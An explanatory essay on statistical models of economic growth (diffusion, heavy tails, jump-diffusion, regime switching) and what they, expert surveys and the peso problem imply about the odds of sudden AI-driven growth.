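# Would AI-driven growth arrive as a jump? Regime changes, heavy tails and the distribution of growth rates

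## Four ways an economy's growth can vary

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Statistical agencies measure this quantity as gross domestic product (GDP), adjust it for inflation, and often divide it by population to get output per person. To see how fast a country can grow without a richer one to copy, economists look at frontier economies, those with the highest technology and income. For most of the past century that has meant the United States, where growth has been very steady. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) puts US output per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold rise at an average of about 2% a year. Growth stayed close to that average over long stretches: 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.50% from 1950 to 1973, and 1.82% from 1973 to 1995.

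Some people expect artificial intelligence to end this pattern. One scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) comes from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth of 30% a year or more could arrive by the end of the decade. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) sees evidence on both sides. A growth rate of 30% is far outside the observed range, which counts against it. But growth sped up earlier in history, and Davidson argues that 120 steady years are too few to rule out another increase.

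Electricity, the internal combustion engine, the transistor and the internet transformed daily life, yet "apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate," the economist Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In the abstract of his essay, Jones nonetheless calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

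Much of the disagreement is about what kind of random process growth is. A long run of years with 2% growth is what we would expect if 20% growth were nearly impossible, but we would usually see such a run even if a rare event could raise growth to 20%. Four processes cover most of the positions people take.

### Growth rates, logs and compounding

A growth rate is the percentage by which real output rises in a year. Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to output that already includes earlier growth. If output starts at Y(0) and grows at rate r for T years, it ends at Y(0) × (1 + r)^T. At 2% a year, output doubles in 35 years. At 20% it doubles in under four years, and at 30% in just over two and a half.

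Economists usually work with the natural logarithm of output, ln Y, because logs turn this repeated multiplication into addition. A year of 2% growth adds 0.0198 to ln Y, a year of 20% adds 0.182, and a year of 30% adds 0.262. When ln Y is plotted over time, steady growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A sudden one-off gain in output appears as a step, after which the line continues at its old slope, while a lasting change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

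### The four processes

The simplest process has a fixed average growth rate with small random shocks around it:

d ln Y = g dt + s dW

Over any short interval dt, log output rises by g times the length of the interval, plus noise equal to s times the change in W. W is a Brownian motion, the standard model of a quantity moved by many tiny, independent shocks. Over a year, those shocks add up to one draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and s sets how much that draw moves log output. This process is called a diffusion, and its path fluctuates but never jumps.

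Postwar US data give a rough estimate of s. Fagiolo, Napoletano and Roventini (2008), in *Are Output Growth-Rate Distributions Fat-Tailed?*, found that US GDP grew by an average of 0.84% a quarter between 1947 and 2005, with a standard deviation of 0.99%. That is about 3.4% a year, with a standard deviation of about 2% if quarters are independent. (The 3.4% is above a g of 2% because it covers total output, and the population was growing too.) Good and bad years largely cancel, so the average growth rate over T years has a standard deviation of only s/√T. With s at 2%, average growth over 50 years would differ from g by more than about 0.55 percentage points only one time in twenty. If growth followed this process with g at 2%, decades of 20% growth would be practically impossible.

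In the formula, every shock shifts the level of output permanently, and growth resumes from the new level. The Great Depression fits this badly. US output per person fell by nearly 20% in four years, but by 1939 the economy was already passing its old peak, as Jones points out, and a decade later the long-run trend looked undisturbed. Economists have argued for decades over whether US output returns to a fixed trend or shocks move the trend itself, and Fagiolo and colleagues described that debate as still unsettled.

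A second process keeps the fixed average and the independent years but drops the normal distribution:

ln Y(t) − ln Y(t−1) = g + s ε(t)

Here each ε(t) is a separate draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Two popular choices are the Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−|x|/a), and the Student-t, whose tail probabilities shrink only as a power of x. The normal density falls off far faster than either, as exp(−x²/2).

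There is good evidence that growth rates have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Fagiolo and colleagues fitted them with a family of densities whose shape parameter, b, equals 2 for the normal and 1 for the Laplace. For quarterly US GDP they estimated b at 1.18, with a standard error of 0.15, so they firmly rejected the normal but could not reject the Laplace. Monthly industrial production since 1921 had even heavier tails, with b at 0.62. The result held after they removed outliers and changes in volatility, and it held in most of the other rich countries they studied. It is less clear how heavy the far tails are. In most countries their family of densities fitted better than the Student-t, which suggests exponential tails, while *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a set of lecture-style notes, describes a consensus on a Laplace centre with power-law tails.

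The shape of the distribution greatly affects the odds of an extreme year. With a yearly mean of 3.4% and a standard deviation of 2%, a year of 20% growth lies about seven and a half standard deviations above the mean. Normal shocks would produce such a year about once in 30 trillion years. With the same standard deviation, Laplace shocks would produce one about every 80,000 years, and Student-t shocks (with three degrees of freedom, chosen for illustration) about every 2,000. The three distributions would look similar within a few percent of zero, where almost all the quarterly data lie, so none of these estimates deserves much confidence. They mostly show that dismissing 20% growth as a "many-sigma event" relies on the assumption of normal shocks at least as much as on facts about the economy.

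Heavy tails do not, however, produce a lasting acceleration. The years are still independent, so a 20% year does not make fast growth more likely the next year. Even with the Student-t figures, the chance that growth is 20% or more in two particular consecutive years is about one in four million.

The third process, jump-diffusion, separates the ordinary wobble from the rare leap. It comes from finance. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, wanted to price options on stocks whose prices sometimes move by a large amount all at once, and split price changes into "normal" vibrations, which reflect a steady trickle of minor news, and "abnormal" ones, which reflect the arrival of something important. Carried over to output, the equation is

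d ln Y = g dt + s dW + J dN

N counts the leaps. It is a Poisson process, so the probability of a leap in any short interval of length dt is λ dt, regardless of how long ago the last one was. J is the size of a leap in log terms and is also random. A leap that raises output by 50% has J = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. When λ is zero, the last term vanishes and only the steady process remains, as in Merton's model. In the equation above, g is the growth rate between leaps, whereas Merton's equation also subtracts a term for the average effect of jumps, so that its drift is the expected return with jumps included.

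Jump-diffusion and heavy tails are more similar than they look. If the rate λ is constant, yearly growth under jump-diffusion is a series of independent draws, most of them modest and a few enormous, so its distribution is heavy-tailed. Merton offered the excess of outliers in stock prices as prima facie evidence for jumps. The two descriptions differ in whether an extreme year is one unusually large draw or a separate kind of event, but in both, growth returns to normal afterwards.

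Regime switching drops that last assumption. Here the average growth rate itself depends on a state of the economy that can change:

d ln Y = g(S) dt + s dW

S is 1 in the old regime and 2 in the new one, and g(1) might be 2% and g(2) 20%. While the economy is in regime 1, the probability of a switch in a short interval dt is h dt, where h is the hazard rate, the yearly probability of a rare event given that it has not yet happened. S is hidden, so observers have to infer it from how output behaves.

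Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, applied this method to the business cycle, with expansion and recession as the two regimes. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives a simplified version. In the quarters that the official US dating committee classed as expansion, the economy grew at an average annual rate of 4.5%, and 95% of expansion quarters were followed by another. The hazard of an expansion ending was therefore 5% a quarter, which implies an average length of about five years.

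The same models can be applied to AI-driven growth, though that switch would be a much rarer event. The probability of staying in the new regime once it has begun then needs to be chosen carefully. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, notes that a permanent switch is the special case where this probability is exactly one. He thinks a smaller value is often more natural, since a government that changes its policy can change it back. He also explains why the model should treat a switch as a chance event. An analyst can always fit one average before some date and another after it, but this doesn't show how anyone before that date should have made forecasts. If the switch is random, the forecaster has to give it a probability in advance.

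Sceptics can reply that "regime" is just a label. Hamilton describes the equivalent view of recessions, in which they are only a string of unusually bad shocks and the line between recession and expansion is arbitrary. Hamilton responds that different forces seem to take over in a downturn, with feedbacks of their own. Lost sales and rising unemployment reinforce each other, while a slow year for invention has no such effect. An argument for an AI regime likewise needs a feedback that did not operate before. Without one, a few years of fast growth are better described as luck. Davidson proposes a feedback in which new ideas raise output, the extra output funds more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas.

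### Fifty years with a step or a bend

A level jump raises output once, whereas a regime change raises growth in every later year. The difference is easy to miss because news reports could describe either as "AI transforms the economy", but calculating output over 50 years makes it clear.

Three economies each start with an output of 1 and have none of the small shocks. The first grows at 2% a year throughout. The second also grows at 2% a year, but its output makes a one-off jump of 50% just after year 30. The third grows at 2% a year for 30 years and then at 20% a year.

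| After year | 2% throughout | 2% with one 50% level jump | 2%, then 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 31 | 1.85 | 2.77 | 2.17 |
| 33 | 1.92 | 2.88 | 3.13 |
| 40 | 2.21 | 3.31 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 2.69 | 4.04 | 69.4 |

By year 50, output has multiplied by about 2.7 with steady 2% growth, 4 with the jump and 69 with the switch. A 50% jump would be astonishing to live through, but it raises average growth over the 50 years only from 2% to 2.8% a year, while the switch raises it to nearly 9%.

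The early years can mislead, though. In year 31 the economy with the level jump grows by 53%, and the one with the regime change by only 20%. The economy with the level jump is the richer of the two for two years, even though its growth soon returns to normal.

Before that, the three economies are identical. They remain so if the same random shocks are added to each, so an economist in year 30 with perfect records could not tell which economy the records came from. With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of going 30 years without a switch is 74%, so the quiet years would not be a strange coincidence. A statistical test can distinguish the paths only with data from after the event. Until then, the case for one path over another has to rest on something other than the output series, such as older history or a theory of what causes growth.

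Merton showed that traders who sell options and hedge as though prices never jump will usually earn a little more than they should, but take a comparatively large loss when a jump comes. He adds that no finite variance, put into the usual pricing formula, would have protected them, so the losses don't come from underestimating the variance. Someone who forecasts 2% growth is in a similar position. The forecasts will look excellent as long as the growth regime doesn't change, and widening the error bands around 2% is a poor substitute for adding a separate term that allows for a change.

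Published estimates of AI's effect are often for the level of GDP rather than its growth rate. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over 20 years, that gain adds a little under 0.9 percentage points a year to growth and then stops. One scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* likewise has a 7% gain spread over ten years, after which growth returns to its historical 2.07%. In both cases, GDP rises gradually to a higher level. These estimates may well be right about the size of that one-time gain, but they leave open whether AI would also change the growth rate lastingly, which depends on whether it changes how fast new gains keep arriving.

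The boundary between a jump and a regime change is not perfectly sharp, because a temporary change in growth can permanently shift the level of output. Suppose growth rises from 2% to 10%, stays there for five years and falls back. Output finishes about 46% above its old path, nearly the same result as the 50% jump. Similarly, Hamilton estimated that a typical US recession, a short spell in a bad regime, goes with a permanent 3% drop in output. So "lasting" has to be part of the definition of a regime change, and a few years of very fast growth are not enough to establish one.

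### How large is explosive, and how fast is sudden?

The extreme case is usually called explosive growth. Davidson defines it as growth in gross world product (GWP), the total value of what the world produces in a year, of more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require GWP in a given year to exceed 130% of its maximum over all previous years. This excludes rebounds. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 100 the next year, growth would be 67%, but it would not count as explosive because output would only have returned to its earlier peak.

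Neither definition refers to the process that produces the growth rate. If the three economies in the table were whole worlds, the one with the level jump would have explosive growth only in year 31, when it grows by 53%. The one that switched to 20% growth would never have it, although it ends up 17 times as rich. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth is that rapid automation within a brief window could cause a surge, which might be only temporary. A change of regime is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a forecast of "explosive growth by 2100" to come true.

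"Sudden" also needs a numerical definition. A reasonable convention is to call a switch sudden if growth moves from its old average to its new one within about a decade. A single year would be too strict, since even a fast-spreading technology takes time to spread, and a century would include almost any change. The speed of the switch also greatly affects output. In the table, the third economy moves to 20% growth overnight, and its output after 50 years is 69 times its starting value. If its growth rate instead rose in a straight line from 2% to 20% over ten years and stayed there, output would be about 31 times its starting value. If the rise took the full 20 years, it would be about 14 times.

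All of these are regime changes, but only the faster two are sudden. The fast scenarios for AI differ in the same way. Aschenbrenner's 30% growth by the end of the decade would be sudden. Another scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* has growth rise in a straight line from 2.07% in 2026 to 18% in 2045 and remain there, which is a huge but gradual regime change. Superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising as the economy gets larger, is different again because the rate never settles at a new average.

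## Forecasts that draw growth from a single distribution

Most long-run growth forecasts have no separate term for a change of regime. Forecasters choose a central rate, usually near 2% a year for output per person, and treat future growth as one draw from a bell-shaped curve around it. They base the curve's width on past variation, expert judgement, or both.

### From yearly shocks to a century's average

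The best argument for a normal curve applies to growth averaged over many years. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent shocks is close to normal even if the shocks are not, provided their variance is finite. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy the tails are, is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution. For the average of 50 independent years of Laplace-distributed growth, it is 3/50, or 0.06, which is very hard to distinguish from zero. Someone forecasting average growth over half a century can therefore accept that single years have heavy tails and still use a normal curve.

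If the forecaster knew the underlying average, that curve would also be very narrow. With yearly shocks of about 2%, as in the postwar United States, average growth over 90 years would have a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. Experts are much less sure. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, asked a small panel of growth specialists for percentiles of future growth in output per person, and compared the answers with a statistical forecast. Their median for the world from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. (In a normal curve the median and the mean are the same.) Yearly shocks alone would produce about a fifth of that spread, so nearly all of it must reflect doubt about the average.

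A standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points makes a large difference over 90 years. Output per person grows about 6.5-fold at 2.1% a year, 17-fold at 3.2% (one standard deviation higher), and only about 2.5-fold at 1.0% (one standard deviation lower).

If the curve is normal, average growth of 5% lies 2.6 standard deviations above the centre and has a chance of about one in 240. Average growth of 10% lies more than seven standard deviations out and has a chance of about one in three trillion. If growth ran at 2% and then switched to 20%, a switch as late as 2084 would bring the average for 2010 to 2100 up to 5%, and a switch in 2060 would bring it to nearly 10%. Read literally, the curve therefore implies odds of trillions to one against a switch to 20% growth by 2060. No survey could support such odds. The panel's answers determine the middle of the distribution, but the far tail comes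 from the choice of a normal curve.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, built a much more thorough statistical forecast. They used output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and, in simplified form, split each country's log output into two parts:

ln Y(i,t) = F(t) + C(i,t)

F is a factor common to all countries, and C is the gap between country i and that common path. The gaps close at very different speeds, in some countries so slowly that a century of data might not show them closing. Projecting both parts forward gives a joint forecast for all the countries over the next 100 years. Pooling the countries narrows the forecast intervals, but they remain very wide.

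A simpler calculation shows where such width can come from. If the average growth rate moves up or down each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of q, the variance of average growth over T years is roughly s²/T + q²T/3, where s is again the size of the yearly shocks. With s at 2 percentage points, q at 0.2 and T at 90, the standard deviation is 1.1 points, the same as in the expert forecast. By the end of the 90 years, the growth rate itself has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so growth of 4%, or of zero, would not be unusual. Growth of 20% would still be more than nine standard deviations away. A forecaster can therefore be uncertain about the long-run average and still all but exclude 20% growth, because a model of this kind lets the growth rate change only gradually.

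### What five groups expect from AI

These forecasts predate today's AI systems, and experts might now answer differently. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, with a survey run between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

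Of the 4,866 people invited, 147 finished the survey, and the researchers then removed those who did not meet their criteria. The economists were younger and more often European than the group the researchers had approached, and only two came from the list of especially well-known economists. When Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to correct for this, their forecasts of growth under rapid AI progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3% for the late 2020s and from 4.0% to 3.5% for the late 2040s.

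Respondents forecast the annualised growth of real US GDP over two five-year periods, beginning at the start of 2025 and the start of 2045. The forecasts are of total output, so they include population growth. Each respondent gave an all-things-considered forecast and then one for each of three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take such a person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do for no more than a person would cost, but don't specify how widely it is used.

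The table gives the median forecasts in percent a year. The bracketed ranges run from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

| Group | Late 2020s, overall | Late 2020s, rapid AI | Late 2040s, overall | Late 2040s, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 (1.2–5.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5 | 3.7 (2.2–6.5) | 3.0 | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) |
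| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 2.5 | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 2.8 | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) |

The overall forecast of 2.5% is a little higher than most government and private forecasts for the late 2020s. Eight of the nine that Karger and colleagues collected lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. But 2.5% is barely above the 2.4% that the United States averaged from 2021 to 2025. In the rapid scenario, the combined median forecast of the economists and AI specialists is 3.5% growth in the late 2020s and 4.0% in the late 2040s, about the pace at which the US economy grew from 1951 to 1973. No group's median is close to 30%.

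Low expectations for AI explain little of this. The average economist gave the moderate scenario a 47% probability and the rapid one 14%. Even if every economist became certain of the rapid scenario, their median forecast for the late 2020s would rise only to 3.3%. In their written comments, economists most often cited slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. They also mentioned ageing, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Superforecasters relied more than anyone else on historical growth rates. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past, since the survey showed a chart of historical growth beside each question.

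Forecasts vary more within each group than between the groups. In the rapid scenario for the late 2040s, the median forecasts of the economists and the AI specialists differ by less than two percentage points, while the middle half of the AI specialists' forecasts runs from 3.1% to 10.0%.

Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's percentiles, pooled the curves and split the total variance by source. For economists' forecasts of the late 2020s, 79% of the variance comes from individual respondents' own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and 16% comes from disagreement between respondents about growth within a scenario. The remaining 5% comes from differences between the scenarios, and almost none of that reflects disagreement over which scenario is likely. The written comments suggest that most respondents read the scenarios in a similar way, though some of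 the apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about what "rapid" progress means.

A shorter version of the survey, sent to a separate panel in February 2026, supports the same conclusion. Economists on that panel gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20%, twice the figure in the main sample, yet their overall growth forecast for the late 2020s was still 2.5%. Greater confidence in AI doesn't seem to change growth forecasts much unless people also change their view of what capable AI does to an economy.

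### One hump or two

A median of 2.5% can come from someone who thinks very fast growth is impossible, or from someone who gives it a real chance. The reason is easiest to see in a mixture of two scenarios:

f(g) = (1 − p) × f₁(g) + p × f₂(g)

Here f₁ is the distribution of growth if nothing fundamental changes, f₂ is the distribution in a fast-growth world, and p is the probability of that world. For illustration, let f₁ be normal with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, close to the economists' pooled forecast for the late 2020s. Let f₂ be normal with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 4 points.

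| Chance of the fast world (p) | Median growth | 90th percentile | Mean growth | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 1% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 5% |
| 12% | 2.8% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 12% |
| 25% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 6.9% | 25% |

Even a one-in-four chance of 20% growth raises the median by less than a percentage point. The 90th percentile also barely changes until p reaches 10%, then jumps from the ordinary world's growth rates to the fast world's. A respondent who gives the fast world a 5% chance and reports all three percentiles honestly will therefore give almost the same answers as one who gives it no chance.

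Fitting a normal curve to those answers makes the problem worse. In the row for 5%, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are about 0.6%, 2.6% and 4.9%. A normal curve through them has a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 points and puts the chance of growth above 10% at about one in 200,000, although the respondent believes it is one in 20. Karger and colleagues used this method for their pooled growth curves, and it suited their aim of dividing up the variance. But it gives each person's forecast a single hump, even if that person believes there should be two.

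With that limit in mind, the economists' answers as a group do look like they have a single peak. Their median forecasts for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting these by the probabilities they gave produces 2.5%, the same as their overall median. The scenarios also overlap heavily. A mixture of two normal curves can have two peaks only if their centres are more than twice the smaller standard deviation apart, or about 2.7 points here. The gap between the rapid scenario and the other two is only about one point.

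There are signs of a mixture elsewhere. In the rapid scenario, 24% of economists, 29% of superforecasters and 36% of AI specialists forecast growth of 5% or more in the late 2020s. The superforecasters who expect this faster growth also expect only 30% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, while the other superforecasters expect 59%. The middle halves of the two sets of answers (25–36% and 54–61%) do not overlap. This is thin evidence, with ten people in the faster-growth group and 22 in the other, but it looks more like two separate views of the future than one wide distribution.

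Some individual forecasts clearly have several peaks. One economist expected growth of 3.5% in the late 2020s, but wrote that "By 2050, my tails become 'weird'". For the late 2040s, this economist entered −100% as the 10th percentile, to represent at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and 20% growth as the best case. A normal distribution cannot sensibly fit a forecast that includes catastrophe, ordinary growth and 20% growth.

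Published forecasts are even more divided. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve are below three percentage points, the lowest being 0.07, and the other two are 18 and 30. The list mixes GDP with narrower measures of productivity, and both high figures come from models in which AI takes over most or all human tasks. The high figures are not quite personal predictions either. Ege Erdil, lead author on the model behind the 30% figure, said he did not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Averaging the 14 estimates would give about four percentage points, a figure that matches none of them.

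### Heavier tails than the normal curve

The normal curve also fits growth in single years poorly, and averaging over several years can't fix that. Canning and colleagues (1998) found in *Scaling the Volatility of GDP Growth Rates* that shocks to countries' yearly growth follow an exponential distribution rather than a normal one. Fagiolo and colleagues later found a similar result for the United States and most other rich countries they studied.

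Canning and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that an economy's many small shocks average out within a year. If economies were collections of independent firms of similar size, one with ten times the output would have ten times as many firms, and the standard deviation of its yearly growth would be about 68% lower. In the data, the standard deviation is proportional to output to the power −0.15, so it is only about 30% lower in an economy ten times larger. Shocks in different parts of an economy evidently move together. A banking panic or a war hits thousands of firms at once, so the central limit theorem gives much less reason to expect the effects to average out.

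Rare disasters dominate the lower tail of growth rates. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) collected episodes in which output per person fell by 15% to 64%, many of them in the two world wars and the Great Depression. He put the chance of such a disaster at 1.5% to 2% a year for a typical country. Economists have since built disasters into many models of asset prices. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds rare AI-driven booms to such a model, in which consumption has a 3.6% chance each year of falling by about 14% (0.15 in log terms).

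That setting shows how badly a normal curve can fail. In ordinary years, consumption in their model grows by 2.5% with a standard deviation of 2%. A disaster year lies seven and a half standard deviations below that average. A normal curve would produce a year that bad about once in 30 trillion years, while the model produces a disaster about once in 28. (The model packs each disaster into a single year. Real ones, like the four-year slide after 1929, often take longer.)

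The historical record doesn't support expecting booms as sudden as collapses. A war can destroy factories and railways in weeks, and a panic can idle them in months. Adding the same capacity takes longer because people have to build it, and at the technological frontier they often have to invent it first. The largest one-year rises in output tend to be recoveries, in which a country puts existing workers and knowledge back to use after a collapse.

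Sustained growth accelerations are quite common. In *Growth Accelerations*, Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005) searched the period since the 1950s for cases where growth in output per person rose by at least two percentage points, stayed high for at least eight years and reached at least 3.5% a year. They found more than 80. A typical country had about a one-in-four chance of starting one in any decade, and most had no clear link to economic reform or political change. This counts against the view that growth rates never shift abruptly, but it is weaker evidence for regime switching than it looks. In a poorer country whose yearly growth has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an eight-year average has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so luck alone would produce some of these episodes.

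The fastest sustained rises in output happened in countries that were catching up with richer ones. For the East Asian growth miracles, Wachter and Wachter report tenfold rises in Japan from 1945 to 1970, Taiwan from 1960 to 1990 and China from 1990 to 2020, and a 13-fold rise in South Korea from 1960 to 1990. The Korean figure works out at 8.9% a year. They label it as output per person, but it is closer to the usual figure for total output. South Korea's population grew by about 70% over those 30 years, so a 13-fold rise in total output would mean seven or eight times as much per person, or about 7% a year.

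On either reading, the most successful economies of the twentieth century grew by less than 10% a year over a generation. At 30% a year, South Korea's 13-fold rise would take less than ten years. These economies could buy machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere, which a frontier economy can't do. Their growth shows that institutions and investment can keep up with several times the frontier rate, which gives some support to people who expect a fast AI economy. But none of them grew that fast by pushing the frontier outward.

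### What heavy tails say about 30% growth

As with a year of 20% growth, heavy-tailed distributions make a year of 30% far more probable than a normal curve does, but they don't give a reliable estimate. Their estimates differ even more at 30% than at 20%. With the postwar US average and standard deviation, Laplace shocks would produce such a year about once in 25 million years, and Student-t shocks with three degrees of freedom about once in 7,000 years.

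Both curves are also symmetric, so including the Great Depression in the data raises the estimated chance of a boom as extreme as the collapse of the early 1930s. If wars and panics cause the falls while invention and investment cause the rises, there is no reason to expect the two tails to match.

Even a correct upper tail would describe only single years, and a lasting rise to 30% needs a change in the average. The regime-switching model shows exactly how much past data can reveal about such a change. If growth has stayed in the old regime for T years, the probability of the observed record is

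e^(−hT) × (the probability of the yearly growth rates, given g(1) and s)

The hazard h appears only in the first factor, so a long record without a switch can limit estimates of how often switches occur. The second factor contains the old average g(1) and the size of the yearly shocks s, and replacing the normal shocks with heavy-tailed ones would change only this factor. The growth rate of the new regime, g(2), appears in neither factor, so the same record would be equally probable whether the next regime brought growth of 5%, 20% or 30%.

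## What 150 years of steady growth can and cannot rule out

After about 150 years of growth near 2%, a rate of 20% looks absurd. People who take a jump seriously reply with an argument about what such a record can measure:

1. Yearly growth rates at the frontier cluster around 2%.
2. All of those years belong to a single growth regime.
3. Data from one regime show how much growth varies within it, but they limit the hazard of leaving it only through the number of years without a switch.
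4. The clustering therefore does not exclude a rare switch to a very different rate.

The third premise comes from the regime-switching formula above, and the modest conclusion follows from it. Even if growth had been between 1.9% and 2.1% every year, the limit on the hazard would be the same.

The clustering is real, but Davidson finds a less regular trend in England and Western Europe than in the United States. Davidson judges from American, English and French data that frontier growth was still speeding up in the nineteenth century and became steady only around 1900. Some of the steadiness may also be a coincidence. Davidson cites an estimate by Hsieh and colleagues (2013) that better use of talent, as women and people of colour moved into better-paid work, explains 20% to 40% of the growth in US output per person over about 60 years. Growth would have been noticeably slower without this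 gain, which cannot be repeated indefinitely.

The record may also span more than one regime, since the slowdown in US growth after 1973 could be counted as a switch. Counting it would raise the estimated hazard of small switches, but the record would still contain no large ones.

Statistical forecasts like the one by Müller, Stock and Watson all but exclude a large switch by assumption. Davidson points out that models of this kind would fit a constant long-run average even to a series that was plainly accelerating. Forecasters who build up output from labour, capital and technology usually assume that frontier technology will keep advancing at its post-1900 pace, which also excludes a break. Both methods are sensible if the twenty-first century resembles the twentieth, but because both assume that it will, their agreement is poor evidence for it.

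### The peso problem

Economists know this difficulty from currency markets. Mexico held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar for more than 20 years before 1976. A statistician who looked only at the exchange rate in that period would have forecast no change with complete confidence. Yet Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than American ones. The usual explanation, generally credited to Milton Friedman, is that depositors wanted compensation for the risk of a devaluation. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell by 46%. A 5% yearly chance of such a fall would justify about 2.3 percentage points of extra interest, even though that interest would have looked like a riskless gain in any year before 1976.

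Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (2001), in *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies*, define a peso problem as a case where events occur in a sample much more or less often than their true probabilities imply, which distorts what researchers infer. Their example is US interest rates in the early 1980s, when the five-year rate peaked at 15.9%. A standard theory holds that long rates reflect the average short rate investors expect. If so, investors expected short rates to average around 15.9%, and a rate of 23% would not have been surprising given normal variation. But the highest short rate in the sample was 16.3%, six months before the five-year rate peaked. Either the theory was wrong, or investors had allowed for a regime of very high rates that never arrived.

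American data alone could not settle this because they did not include the unseen regime. Bekaert and colleagues pooled data from seven developed countries, including Italy, Japan and Australia, where short rates had risen above 19%. They assumed that interest rates in all seven came from the same distribution. Pooling considerably weakened the evidence against the theory, but the data still rejected it, so the unseen regime explained only part of the anomaly. Without a test like this, it is easy to overstate how much a peso problem explains.

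Pooling data across countries would help much less with growth. Ten frontier economies observed for 150 years provide 1,500 country-years, which would reduce the highest plausible hazard tenfold if the countries were independent. But they share technology, so together they are closer to one observation than to ten. Davidson quotes Jones's remark that Belgium does not grow mainly on ideas invented by Belgians. An invention that could lift American growth to 20% would soon reach Belgium too, and until someone makes it, its effect can't appear in either country's record.

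The peso's fall was a level jump, since it happened once and left no lasting trend. The discussion paper *Peso Problems* uses a broader definition of a peso problem, which refers to possible discrete shifts in the distribution of future shocks and so also covers regime changes.

Davidson's version of the argument for AI, the "ignorance story", starts from distrust of theory. If economists cannot explain why growth rose over the past 10,000 years, or why frontier growth then held steady, they cannot know how long steady growth will last or whether growth will rise again. They should therefore give some weight to each of continued steady growth, explosive growth and paths that resemble neither. To exclude explosive growth, a sceptic would have to show that sufficiently capable AI will not arrive this century, or reject every growth model in which such AI causes an explosion.

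Davidson uses similar reasoning against the objection that no country has ever grown at close to 30% a year. In 1750, world output had never grown faster than about 0.3% a year, and the same objection would have ruled out the 3% that came later. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the observed range as a hard limit, but a weaker reason to expect a jump soon. On Davidson's own figures, the rise from 0.3% to 3% took more than 150 years, so a forecast that growth would not rise tenfold within 30 years would have been right in every generation. Davidson accepts that a tenfold rise by 2100 would be faster than any before it, and relies on evidence that past accelerations came at shrinking intervals.

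### From quiet years to a hazard rate

If the hazard of switching to a new growth regime is a constant h per year, the probability of 150 years without a switch is e^(−150h). That is 47% for a hazard of 0.5% a year, 22% for 1% and 5% for 2%, which makes 2% a year the conventional 95% upper bound. At that rate, the chance of a switch within the next 30 years is 45%, so 150 years of steady growth cannot rule out a nearly even chance of a new regime by the 2050s at the 95% confidence level.

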